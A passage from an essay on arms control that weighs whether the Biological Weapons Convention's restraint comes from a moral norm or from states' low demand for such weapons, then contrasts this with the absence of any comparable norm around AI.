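Supporters of the Convention can reply that it has worked better than its instruments would suggest. CBW Events says that biological weapons "did not become widespread", although many commentators had feared they would, and gives the Convention a major part of the credit. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* draws a similar contrast between a strong norm and weak institutions. On this view, states refrain from making such weapons mainly because almost everyone regards them as illegitimate, and inspectors would be useful but secondary.

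Few of the convention's 189 parties are accused of violating it today. In recent editions of its yearly compliance report, the U.S. Department of State judges that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, and raises concerns about China and Iran. The accused governments reject these claims.

Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet programme only from defectors, which shows why a short list of accused states doesn't prove that few states have programmes. The length of the list also depends on how many programmes outsiders notice. If two are known, there are probably about four in total if outsiders notice half of them, or about ten if they notice one in five.

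States can also be accused falsely, as Iraq was in 2003. The list of accused states is therefore an unreliable count of violators, but the errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion that most parties comply. Even ten secret programmes, though alarming, would involve only about one party in twenty.

It is harder to say that the norm is the reason. Other governments may have cared little about the treaty and shared the Nixon administration's low opinion of biological weapons' military value. The weapons are unpredictable and can harm the side that uses them. Nuclear weapons are subject to the best-developed inspection system of any weapon, but nine states have them anyway because they think the weapons are worth having. Demand for a weapon seems to matter at least as much as the quality of inspections.

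Some evidence does suggest that the norm influences governments. None openly claims a right to biological weapons, and those that have made them since 1975 have gone to great trouble to hide it. Secrecy makes the weapons less useful, since a government that denies having a weapon cannot use it to deter anyone and will find it hard to train an army with it. When Yeltsin admitted the Soviet programme in 1992, he promised to end it and did not defend it. Russia's 2022 campaign also relied on the norm, because the accusation would have been pointless if nobody minded biological weapons.

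The norm therefore probably explains some of the restraint, mostly among states that were only mildly tempted. It did not stop the Soviet leadership, which wanted the weapons badly and expected to get away with it. It also does not make other governments eager to enforce the rules. Lentzos reads the low attendance at the 2022 meeting as a sign that most parties would rather talk about compliance than deal with a case.

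AI has no comparable norm. Most people have never seen a biological weapon and are repelled by the idea, while hundreds of millions use AI systems at work or at home. Governments regard leadership in AI as a source of wealth and military strength, and companies advertise the capabilities that a treaty might restrict. A narrower taboo might still form, for example against releasing agents that nobody can shut down, but the temptation to break it would be much stronger than what the Convention's parties faced in 1972.
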